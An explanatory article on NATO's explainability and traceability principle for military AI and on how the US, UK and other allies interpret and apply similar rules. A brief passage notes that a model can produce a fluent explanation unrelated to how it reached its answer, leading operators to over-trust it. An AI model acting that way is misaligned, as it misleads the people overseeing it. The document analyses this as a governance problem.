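# NATO's explainability and traceability principle for military AI and how allies interpret it

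## What the principle says and how NATO applies it

Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 North American and European states, have committed to an explainability and traceability principle for the artificial intelligence they develop or deploy for defence. It is the third of six Principles of Responsible Use, which allied defence ministers endorsed in October 2021 as part of NATO's first AI strategy. It is broadly meant to let people understand a military AI system well enough for the purpose at hand and check how others built and tested it.

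The principle addresses a known difficulty with machine learning. Engineers train an image classifier or a language model on data instead of writing out the rules it follows. The result is a very large set of numerical settings that produces useful outputs without reasons a person could read. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from NATO headquarters, listed "still a black box" among the main challenges of AI and added that this affects the trust of decision-makers, operational users and the public.

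### The wording

NATO states the principle in two sentences in the public summary of its 2021 strategy. Under the first, AI applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through "the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The second adds "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms at either a NATO and/or national level". The summary does not define explainability or traceability, and the two sentences do not use either word from the principle's title.

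The word "appropriately" causes most of the difficulty, because the allies attached no scale to it. A drone operator with ten seconds to accept or reject a detection can use a confidence score and perhaps a marked area of the image. An engineer fixing a fault wants the training data and the test results. A lawyer conducting a weapon review (a state's check, before it uses a new weapon, that the use would comply with international law) needs to know how the system behaves in the conditions where troops will use it. Each of them could consider a different level of explanation appropriate. The allies could have tied the level to the risk of the task or the role of the user, but they did neither. Two of the other principles also use "appropriate", in "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "appropriate human-machine interaction", so the wording looks deliberate.

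The choice is reasonable because the principles cover every type of AI application, from office software to weapons. In October 2022, when ministers set up a board to apply the principles, NATO was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. A rule strict enough for a targeting aid would be far too strict for a program that sorts weather records. NATO's plan for autonomous systems applies the same six principles to any of those systems that rely on AI. Because the principles are so broad, however, two allies can field the same software, give their operators very different amounts of explanation, and both claim to comply.

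"Understandable" and "transparent" are separate requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. Transparency depends on what the system's owner discloses, and a developer can publish every setting of a large neural network without helping readers understand its decisions. A ministry can also give its operators clear reasons for each alert while keeping the training data secret from everyone else, including allies. Armed forces have obvious motives for secrecy, and NATO did not specify who should have access to what information.

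The next phrase in the principle is "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". "Sources" might mean data sources, source code or the origin of a piece of intelligence. Data sources seem most likely, since all three items would then concern how people built and checked the system rather than properties of the model itself. An ally could therefore argue that a neural network whose decisions nobody can explain still meets the principle, provided that reviewers can examine its data, design and tests. The counter-argument rests on the word "including". If review procedures are only one part of what the allies promised, then "understandable" must add something for the person who uses the system, or the word is redundant. This stricter reading fits the grammar better, but the plans for NATO's certification standard suggest that what NATO went on to build fits the more permissive one.

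The sentence on checks also supports a permissive reading. Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. Testers can do both without explaining how the system works. For example, they can measure that a classifier finds 94 of 100 vehicles in a set of test images without learning how it finds them. The allies placed such checks under this principle, which lets evidence of performance count towards understandability.

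The principle allows a check at "either a NATO and/or national" level, so NATO, the state concerned, or both can carry it out. An ally that examines its own system in its own laboratory, against its own criteria, and shares the results with nobody satisfies this wording. Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, the British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a possible consequence in a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). In his hypothetical case, two allies each train a model on national imagery, using national labelling conventions and priorities, and send the same NATO commander contradictory reports. To choose between them, the commander would need to know whose model produced which report, on what training data and with what documented assumptions. In May 2026, more than four years after the allies adopted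 the principle, Lynch was still calling for agreed standards on training, documentation and attribution.

### Explainability without traceability, and the reverse

Explainability is how well a person can learn why an AI system gave a particular output. Traceability is how fully people have recorded a system's data, design, tests and actions so that others can check them.

An AI system can be highly traceable but barely explainable. Suppose a neural network scans satellite photographs for tanks. Its developers kept every training image with its origin and label, numbered each version of the software and filed the test results. The system logs each detection with the time, the image and a score. If it mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, investigators can quickly establish which version made the error, on which photograph and with what score. They may also discover that the training set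 held only forty pictures of farm machinery, which gives them a plausible guess about the cause. But they cannot establish which features of this photograph led the network to classify the harvester as a tank.

A short list of hand-written rules can be explainable without being traceable. If the software flags any vehicle longer than nine metres that stops near a depot, anyone can see why it flagged a given lorry. But if nobody logged the alerts or recorded who chose nine metres and on what evidence, an inspector has no records to examine.

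The difference between traceability and explainability affects how much a government can safely promise. Traceability mostly takes discipline and money, because someone has to keep the records and the supplier has to hand them over. Engineers may be unable to make a given model explainable however much a government spends, at least if an explanation has to identify the true cause of an output rather than give a plausible story about it.

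### The other principles and the status of the text

The remaining five principles, in brief:

- Lawfulness: allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise judgement and care, and clear human responsibility applies.
- Reliability: each application has "explicit, well-defined use cases", and allies test its safety, security and robustness within them for as long as it is in service.
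- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: allies take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data sets.

Accountability, reliability and governability all depend on explainability and traceability. An inquiry cannot fairly hold an officer responsible for following a machine's recommendation if there is no record of what it recommended. Testers who do not know which images a model was trained on cannot rule out that their test images were among them, in which case a high score means little. An operator who is supposed to switch off a misbehaving system must first notice the misbehaviour, which requires some understanding of what the system is doing and why. Good records would meet most of the inquiry's and the testers' needs but would do little for the operator, who needs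 an explanation while the system is running.

The allies made a political commitment. They "commit to ensuring" that the applications they develop or consider for deployment will follow the principles at the various stages of each application's life, so the commitment applies well before a system is fielded. The summary sets no deadline and provides for no inspection or penalty. The principles do not "affect or supersede" existing national or international obligations and commitments. A state with stricter rules keeps them, and a state that had already published its own principles could continue to use them. The US Defense Department, for example, had published principles in 2020, including one that AI should be "traceable".

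NATO describes the principles as a "baseline" for allies, intended partly to let their systems work together. As a minimum standard, "appropriately understandable" is hard to fail, but some governments relied on it. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, Europeans assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the agreed principles, but US policy has since set aside many of the concerns behind them.

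### The 2024 revision

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO published a summary, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted at the time that the full document had not been released. The summary lists the six principles by name but gives no new wording for them, so the two sentences from 2021 remain the public text of the explainability and traceability principle.

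The technology had changed more than the principles since the first strategy, which came out a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The revision includes a good deal about generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio. NATO calls it "vital" to use these tools, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also distinguishes narrow AI, which engineers design for specific tasks, from frontier or foundation models, which can take on many.

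That separation makes the older principles harder to apply. The reliability principle requires explicit, well-defined use cases, but a multi-purpose model comes without them, so the armed forces have to supply them. Traceability is harder when a ministry licenses a commercial model instead of owning it, because the ministry may never see the records of the training data. The summary mentions technical and governance issues when militaries adopt products from the civilian market, but offers no solution to them. It also gives no guidance on how understandable a language model has to be, or to whom.

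The 2024 text adds measures for checking AI systems. NATO wants a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the "key elements" of an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2021 summary suggested only that national test centres "could support" NATO's ambition, whereas the 2024 text commits the alliance to using the centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that runs technology competitions for companies. NATO's overview *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) records that DIANA's network doubled in March 2024 to 182 test centres in 28 allied countries.

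Under the revised strategy, these facilities should be able to determine whether allies can use an application safely and in accordance with the principles. Testing reliability is a demanding but familiar task. To test explainability, a centre would first need a measure, such as how often operators correctly predict that the system is about to fail, but the summary doesn't propose one. NATO also acknowledged that it needed to know more about which testers and certification bodies existed and how mature they were. It had yet to develop its baseline recommendation of best practices in testing and certification.

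### The Review Board

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is supposed to turn the principles into working practice. On 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to establish it to govern AI and data across the NATO Enterprise, meaning NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies but not its members' armed forces. Each member state nominates one person. Under NATO's founding summary, nominees may come from government, universities, companies or civil society, with expertise ranging from computer science to law and philosophy.

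The Board's work starts with toolkits that help project teams apply the six principles. AI project leaders in the NATO Enterprise then periodically assess their own projects against the principles. The Board is then meant to issue a certification standard, which the NATO Enterprise must comply with once it is issued. The Board also shares what it learns with the member states, which may adopt any of it "on a voluntary basis".

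So if the Board can bind anyone, it is only NATO's own organisation, which is small compared with its members' armed forces. Even there, the same project owner who wants a system in service fills in its assessment. The founding summary doesn't mention an outside auditor or a power to stop a project, but it does instruct the Board to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. The Board is more like an advisory service than a regulator, which is probably the most that the 30 governments then in the alliance would have accepted.

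The planned certification is for a "process standard", which certifies that a team followed certain steps but does not certify the finished product. This format suits traceability well, since recording data sources, documenting design decisions and filing test results are all steps. It suits explainability poorly because whether a tired watch officer can understand an alert is an outcome. A process certificate would help show this only if the standard required a trial with real users.

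The Board's early plans show a similar emphasis. It met on 7 February 2023 to begin drafting, and NATO (2023) announced that the standard would translate the principles into concrete checks, "notably in terms of governability, traceability and reliability". The list omits explainability. The wording of a press notice is weak evidence, and "notably" allows for other items, but the three NATO named are the ones an assessor can check most easily from documents and test reports. The standard was also now meant to help industries and institutions across the alliance, whereas in October 2022 it had been intended for new projects in the NATO Enterprise.

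### What the Board has issued

NATO expected to complete the standard by the end of 2023, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that it has. NATO's timeline of its technology policies, on a page updated in November 2026, lists the meeting at which drafting began but no finished standard in the rest of 2023 or the first half of 2024. On the same page, NATO still calls the Board the "focal point" of its efforts to govern AI. In slides from May 2024, five months after the deadline, Nguyen presented standards, assessments and toolkits as the Board's work but announced no finished product.

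Matthew K. Johnson, then head of responsible AI at the Pentagon, told a conference in autumn 2024 that the Pentagon had worked with NATO to develop a version of its responsible AI toolkit. The original, public since November 2023, is essentially an interactive checklist that takes officials through the relevant law, ethics and good practice. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reported that the two sides matched the NATO version's contents to NATO's principles. Pentagon slides from August 2024, in CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), also list a NATO version among the toolkit's priorities. Johnson told Breaking Defense that the NATO version was not publicly available.

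There is an unpublished toolkit, so there may also be an unpublished standard. That might be enough for insiders. Johnson hoped that if allies aligned their procedures, one country could accept a model that another had certified without repeating the whole process, and officials can arrange that privately. Companies that want to sell to several allies are worse off, as is anyone outside government who wants to know what "appropriately understandable" has come to mean.

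Some indirect evidence suggests that no usable certificate is available. The NATO Innovation Fund, a one-billion-euro venture capital fund backed by 24 allies, has to judge whether start-ups follow the principles. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) sets out the fund's own framework for this, with five criteria that range from a company's strategy and leadership to its fit with the principles. The document explains the Board's role in wording from 2022 and describes NATO as still "building relevant frameworks" for AI and other technologies. The fund would have good reason to ask for a NATO certificate if companies could obtain one. Some of this text may be old, so the evidence is only suggestive.

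Other forms of approval have moved faster. In 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, partly through "NATO standards of approval", though NATO's description does not connect these standards with the principles. The alliance's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command platform, has full security accreditation, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, but that accreditation does not show that users can understand the system's outputs.

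Progress at the national level is no easier to follow. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up their purchasing. They urged governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, including those on traceability and explainability, as concrete specifications: acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols. A ministry could readily write most of these into a contract. The documentation requirements would cover traceability reasonably well, but error rates and confidence thresholds measure only accuracy and confidence, so a supplier could meet them with a model that doesn't explain its outputs to its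 operator.

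## The United States: from traceable to controllable systems

Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted the Pentagon's AI principles on 21 February 2020, twenty months before NATO adopted its own. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced them four days later. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the Pentagon develops and deploys AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how it is built and operated. This includes using "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

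NATO almost certainly worked from this text when drafting its principles. Its phrase "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" looks like a shortened form of the American list, which makes it more likely that "sources" means data sources. NATO also kept the "appropriate" level, and its principles on responsibility and reliability repeat American phrases almost word for word.

The largest change is that NATO's principle describes what an application should be like, whereas the American one describes what certain staff should know. The Pentagon can therefore make progress through training, for example by teaching image analysts how neural networks go wrong, even if the networks stay as opaque as before. Such training does less for NATO's principle, because "understandable" is a property of the application. NATO's text therefore looks stricter on engineers, but it also replaces "auditable"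 and "documentation", the terms an inspector could most easily enforce, with "review".

The Pentagon's list of AI principles mentions testing only under "reliable", so a good test score does not clearly count towards traceability, although it can under NATO's wording.

Neither text clearly requires an explanation for a particular output. The American principle covers technology, development and operating methods, which are all general subjects. An analyst could understand all three and still not know why the software marked one lorry and ignored another.

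### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon went further for weapons in January 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a new version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. It reprints the five principles and requires any AI in these weapons to follow them.

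The directive also makes traceability a design requirement. The technology inside a weapon and the data behind it must be, to an appropriate level, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The level depends on "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement" (an attack the operator did not intend) and on the consequences of outsiders interfering with the system. The directive therefore specifies who must be able to understand the system and what determines how explainable it must be, both of which are missing from NATO's principle. It sets no thresholds, but a programme manager at least knows that a weapon must be more explainable if its mistakes would be more dangerous.

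"Explainable by" is an odd phrase because, read literally, it means the relevant personnel give the explanation. An engineer who can explain a missile's target-recognition software to a review panel might satisfy the clause, even if the operator sees no reasons on the screen. The drafters may have meant "explainable to". A neural network can meet the literal requirement more easily, since an engineer can describe its training data, design and known failures without being able to account for each decision.

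Separate rules cover the operator's interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules help operators see what the system is doing and stop it, but they don't cover why it picked a target. Yet their stated purpose is broader, since they are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. A strict official could argue that an informed decision requires knowing some of the reasons a target was selected.

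The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* highlights the further requirement that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Knowing the limitations can partly make up for a missing explanation. For example, an operator who knows that a classifier confuses combine harvesters with tanks will know to double-check any tank it reports in a wheat field.

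The directive also requires reviews at which senior officials can ask questions. Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, nor do some defensive systems that shoot at incoming threats under an operator's supervision.

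The more serious gap is that the directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The "explainable" clause may therefore not cover software that helps a headquarters draw up a list of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

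Hicks's directive assigned two Pentagon offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. The wider programme has gone slowly, according to an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI by April 2026. It had completed about 55 percent, against a target of 76 percent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The auditors also found that officials counted completed tasks but did not measure whether responsible AI was taking hold. Without such a measure, the Pentagon would struggle to show how many of its systems are explainable.

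### The 2026 strategy and memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He set out to clarify "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under the strategy, the Pentagon must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

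In 2020, responsible AI consisted mainly of demands the Pentagon made of itself, whereas Hegseth's version consists largely of demands on suppliers. Those demands do not include understanding or auditing. An "any lawful use" term defines what the Pentagon may do with a model but gives it no right to see the training data or the developer's test results, although officials remain free to negotiate for these too.

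Hegseth's timetable may matter more for traceability than his definition does. He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Each new version makes part of the old record out of date, because the test results, the list of known failures and the operators' sense of when to distrust the output all come from the previous version. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

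The strategy does include some provisions for openness. One of its seven leading projects, on deterrence, is supposed to produce "interpretable results", and programme managers must require enough documentation for outside companies to connect their own components. That documentation would help an auditor somewhat, though Hegseth wants it so that the Pentagon can replace components quickly.

President Trump followed on 5 June with a memorandum for the whole national security establishment, including the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that all the AI these bodies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines the terms as follows:

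- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary.

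The public text names neither explainability nor traceability. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which might.

Controllability requires some transparency, since nobody can monitor a system that gives no sign of what it is doing. But monitoring works without explanation only where operators can notice mistakes in time to correct them. An operator who sees a drone drift off its route can correct it without first knowing the cause. A mistaken target recommendation, however, looks just like a correct one, and the mistake may become apparent only after the strike. The operator therefore needs grounds for the recommendation before approving it, or an independent way to check the target.

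Steerability leaves a similar gap. Engineers can change how a model behaves through further training or new instructions without knowing what has changed inside it, although "internal behavior" sounds as though they would have to understand the model's workings.

Traceability fares better under the memorandum, although the text doesn't use the word. No company may materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so someone has to keep track of versions. Trump also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validation and to start a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. The curriculum is probably the memorandum's closest equivalent to the "appropriate understanding" of 2020.

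### Arguments over the new approach

The administration argues first that the military needs to adopt AI faster. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a soldier who lacks a useful tool is also in danger, and a long approval process also harms people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds that AI can help protect troops and reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise.

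Supporters argue that the military can move quickly without abandoning control. The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and a test range for national security uses, and it keeps commanders responsible "at every level of command". A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see the memorandum as "a dramatic break" and that it emphasises the right things about testing, steerability and controllability.

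This has some merit, particularly for explainability. A model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and that explanation may lead an operator to trust the model more. A measured error rate is less satisfying but harder to fake. If the choice were between good tests and bad explanations, the tests would be the better safeguard.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubts that the tests will be good. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had done enough analysis to rewrite Directive 3000.09 in the 90 days that Trump allowed. He worried about friendly fire, and about an accident that might lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. His office said he objected to any revision that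 shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited human judgement over the use of force.

The administration can answer that the memorandum orders testing and asks for "deliberate adoption". But the January strategy weakens that answer, because in it Hegseth ordered officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". He may have meant that they should remove whatever delays the tests, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the tests are themselves among the blockers.

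Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised a different objection, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The chain-of-command argument does not really answer this. It establishes who is accountable for a bad strike, but the witnesses questioned whether the person approving the strike could have known it was bad. A commander who has seconds to decide and cannot examine the grounds for a strike is legally accountable but has little chance of catching an error.

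Other critics think the safeguards are mostly rhetoric. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reported on a letter in which Democratic lawmakers said the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations.

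Outside observers disagree about whether US policy is becoming more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift away from putting governance first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counted the same memorandum among the signs of a more cautious administration. Both readings are defensible because Trump ordered both speed and assurance without ranking them. Hegseth's strategy, which favours speed, is the better guide to what the Pentagon will prioritise when the two conflict.

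### What remains in force

Neither Hegseth nor Trump has publicly repealed the 2020 principles. Hegseth's strategy does not mention them. Trump rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, Joe Biden's policy on AI in national security, together with "associated guidance", but the principles date from Trump's first term and do not depend on Biden's memorandum. Lopez's notice of their adoption was still on the Pentagon information office's website in October 2026, but this is weak evidence that they remain in force, since old news items often stay online. The directive is stronger evidence because it reproduces the principles in full, so they apply to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as long as the 2023 version stands.

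The Pentagon's AI principles could still change without any announcement. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and Trump ordered agencies to update their policies to match his memorandum. The "traceable" principle does not contradict either document, but "equitable", which concerns unintended bias, seems more at risk given Hegseth's hostility to what he calls social ideology.

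The new Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September 2026. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new version was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text and withheld it. The 2023 version was public, so keeping its successor secret would be a change. Until a new text appears, nobody outside government can know whether the "explainable" clause will remain. Trump's instructions require the update to be consistent with reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. They do not require the clause's removal, since a weapon can have all four qualities and also be explainable.

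Congress could settle part of the matter by law. It already requires the Pentagon to report waivers under the directive within 30 days, under a provision titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Further proposals are attached to the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual legislation that sets much of the Pentagon's policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put strong safeguards into the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

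Kelly's provision concerns who decides, and a person can have that authority without understanding the system's recommendation. A House proposal could do more for explainability. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". If the proposal became law and the new directive kept the 2023 clause, the explainability requirement could apply to software that proposes targets and plans. If the Pentagon drops the clause first, the wider directive will contain whatever replaced it instead.

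## The United Kingdom, other European allies and Canada

The British Ministry of Defence has published far more detailed rules on understanding AI than NATO has. It set out a principle in June 2022, eight months after NATO adopted its own, and in November 2024 it published a directive for applying it. How demanding such texts are depends partly on who must understand a system, what they must understand about it, when they must do so (during design, legal review, use or a later investigation), and whether the rule is binding on anyone.

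### The principle of understanding

The UK principle comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on all military AI, from back-office software to weapons. Under this principle, "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and developers must design the means of understanding into the system. The statement's other four principles are human-centricity, responsibility, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months, so the work probably began before NATO adopted its principles. That may be why "relevant individuals" resembles "relevant personnel" in the Pentagon's 2020 principle.

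The ministry went further than NATO or the Pentagon by including outputs, since neither of them clearly asked for anyone to understand a particular result. But its explanation of the principle is more modest. Staff may need to know a system's purpose, its general strengths and limitations, how it performs and fails, and the conditions in which they should not use it. As with the Pentagon's principle, someone could know all of this and still not know why the system produced a particular output.

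The ministry also conceded that some machine learning systems are "difficult to fully explain". It therefore wants auditors to be able to check a system or its outputs thoroughly enough to satisfy the people who are formally accountable. Auditing outputs can mean little more than testing them against known answers. And because the standard is whether the accountable people are satisfied, an incurious commander may ask for very little. However, whoever answers for a system's mistakes has a good reason to ask hard questions, and probably knows the task better than someone setting a general threshold would.

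Suppliers, allied forces and civilians should also have an understanding suited to their situation, although the ministry considers absolute transparency neither desirable nor practicable.

An explanation during use would sometimes be of little use to the person operating the system. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. People then exercise control through limits set beforehand, and the officers who set them need to understand the system well.

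### Who has to understand what

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It applies to all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. It covers object-recognition software, planning aids and language models for human resources, but not ordinary search engines or low-risk uses of office assistants. Unlike the American directive on autonomous weapons, it includes planning aids, so a British headquarters tool that proposes targets comes under the same rules on understanding as a missile does.

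Teams must identify every group that interacts with the system or its development. The ministry's examples include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. Teams then analyse what each group does with the system to work out how much the group needs to understand. For a tool that plans routes for supply convoys, the drivers might need to know only that software chose the road and that it has no data on recent flooding. The planner would need to know which factors the software weighs, and a safety regulator would want the test results. NATO offers no such method for deciding what "appropriately" means, though in Britain the result still depends on the team's judgement.

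JSP 936 says that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain a single AI decision in terms a person would understand, and that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". The ministry reasons that if testing and validation establish how well a system works and how risky it is, officials can judge whether the benefits justify using it.

This is a sound way to decide whether to field a system. If a detector is wrong in two of every hundred alerts, a commander can weigh that against the alternatives without knowing how it works. But an operator looking at one alert needs to know whether that alert is wrong, and the average error rate doesn't help with that. The ministry partly addresses this by saying that models should come with explanations of their output and measures of uncertainty that users can understand. Where AI advises an operator, the team should also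 identify other sources of information and where they come from. A separate source is probably the most useful of these, because the operator can check the advice against it without understanding the model.

### What is compulsory

The drafters of JSP 936 used "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. Sorting the relevant paragraphs by verb gives a good idea of the ministry's priorities. Teams must:

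- work out what level of understanding each group needs;
- record where data came from, from collection until the AI takes it in;
- keep all data that influences the output under version control;
- supply each model intended for real use with information such as its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

By contrast, the ministry uses only "should" when it asks teams to tailor explanations to each group, put mechanisms for understanding in place, choose interpretable models and design interfaces that make the system's behaviour clear. Traceability is therefore largely compulsory and explainability largely advisory. But the ministry reprints the 2022 principle with its "must", so a team that ignored all the advice would have trouble claiming to comply. The division still makes sense, because promising records is much safer for a team than promising explanations.

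Software engineers also use "traceability" in a narrower sense, to mean that each requirement can be traced to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. An engineer can point to the lines of code that make a drone turn back when its battery falls to 20 percent, but no such lines exist for recognising a tank, which the drone does with a trained network. The ministry acknowledges that requirements often cannot be traced all the way through in machine learning. Teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. The data records therefore have to make up for the missing link between requirement and code, which partly explains why the rules on them are so strict.

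The requirements may be too strict for commercial models. Teams must document the provenance of all training and test data, including data from third parties, but a team that licenses a large language model may never see that data. Where compliance is impossible, the team can "tailor" the requirements, provided that it assesses and manages the extra risk. Where security or intellectual property prevents full visibility, it should find another way to gain sufficient understanding. Some flexibility is unavoidable, but it makes the most opaque models the most likely to get an exception.

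The ministry has fewer rules for records of use. Teams must monitor a system's performance, and documents or images made with AI must be labelled as such if the system is in scope, but the ministry does not explicitly require a log of every output, which an investigator might badly need. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the outside experts who advise the ministry called traceability "a key concept" and suggested that doctrine could look at how operators keep track when different AI systems inform many small actions, and how they are checked. Suppose one program ranks intelligence reports, another merges radar tracks and a third decides where to send a drone. None of them selects a target, but together they may largely determine which target a commander sees.

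### Who signs off

Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Under JSP 936 the rating determines who must approve:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate to its normal processes |
| Major | A body with oversight of all of defence, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
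| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |

AI in weapons and in "novel and contentious" applications merits special attention, and teams must refer it to the ministry's central AI policy unit if the risk is high enough.

The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, so it is reliable only if the safeguards are realistic. If a team proposes that an operator will check every alert, for example, the rating might fall from severe to moderate. But if the operator cannot judge the alerts, or has stopped checking them because the system is usually right, the true risk is higher and the senior officials who should have seen the project never see it. Explainability therefore matters to the approval process, even though the ministry sets no minimum level of it for each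 rating. For projects at major risk or above, teams should also record why they chose AI over existing technology, given AI's potential for "unpredictable and opaque behaviour".

Each large organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Seventeen organisations, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had done so by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure that their organisations have suitable processes and submit yearly statements with evidence that an auditor can check. They do not test or certify systems, and project owners manage most risks locally. Big or risky projects should have independent ethics assurance, but this too is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

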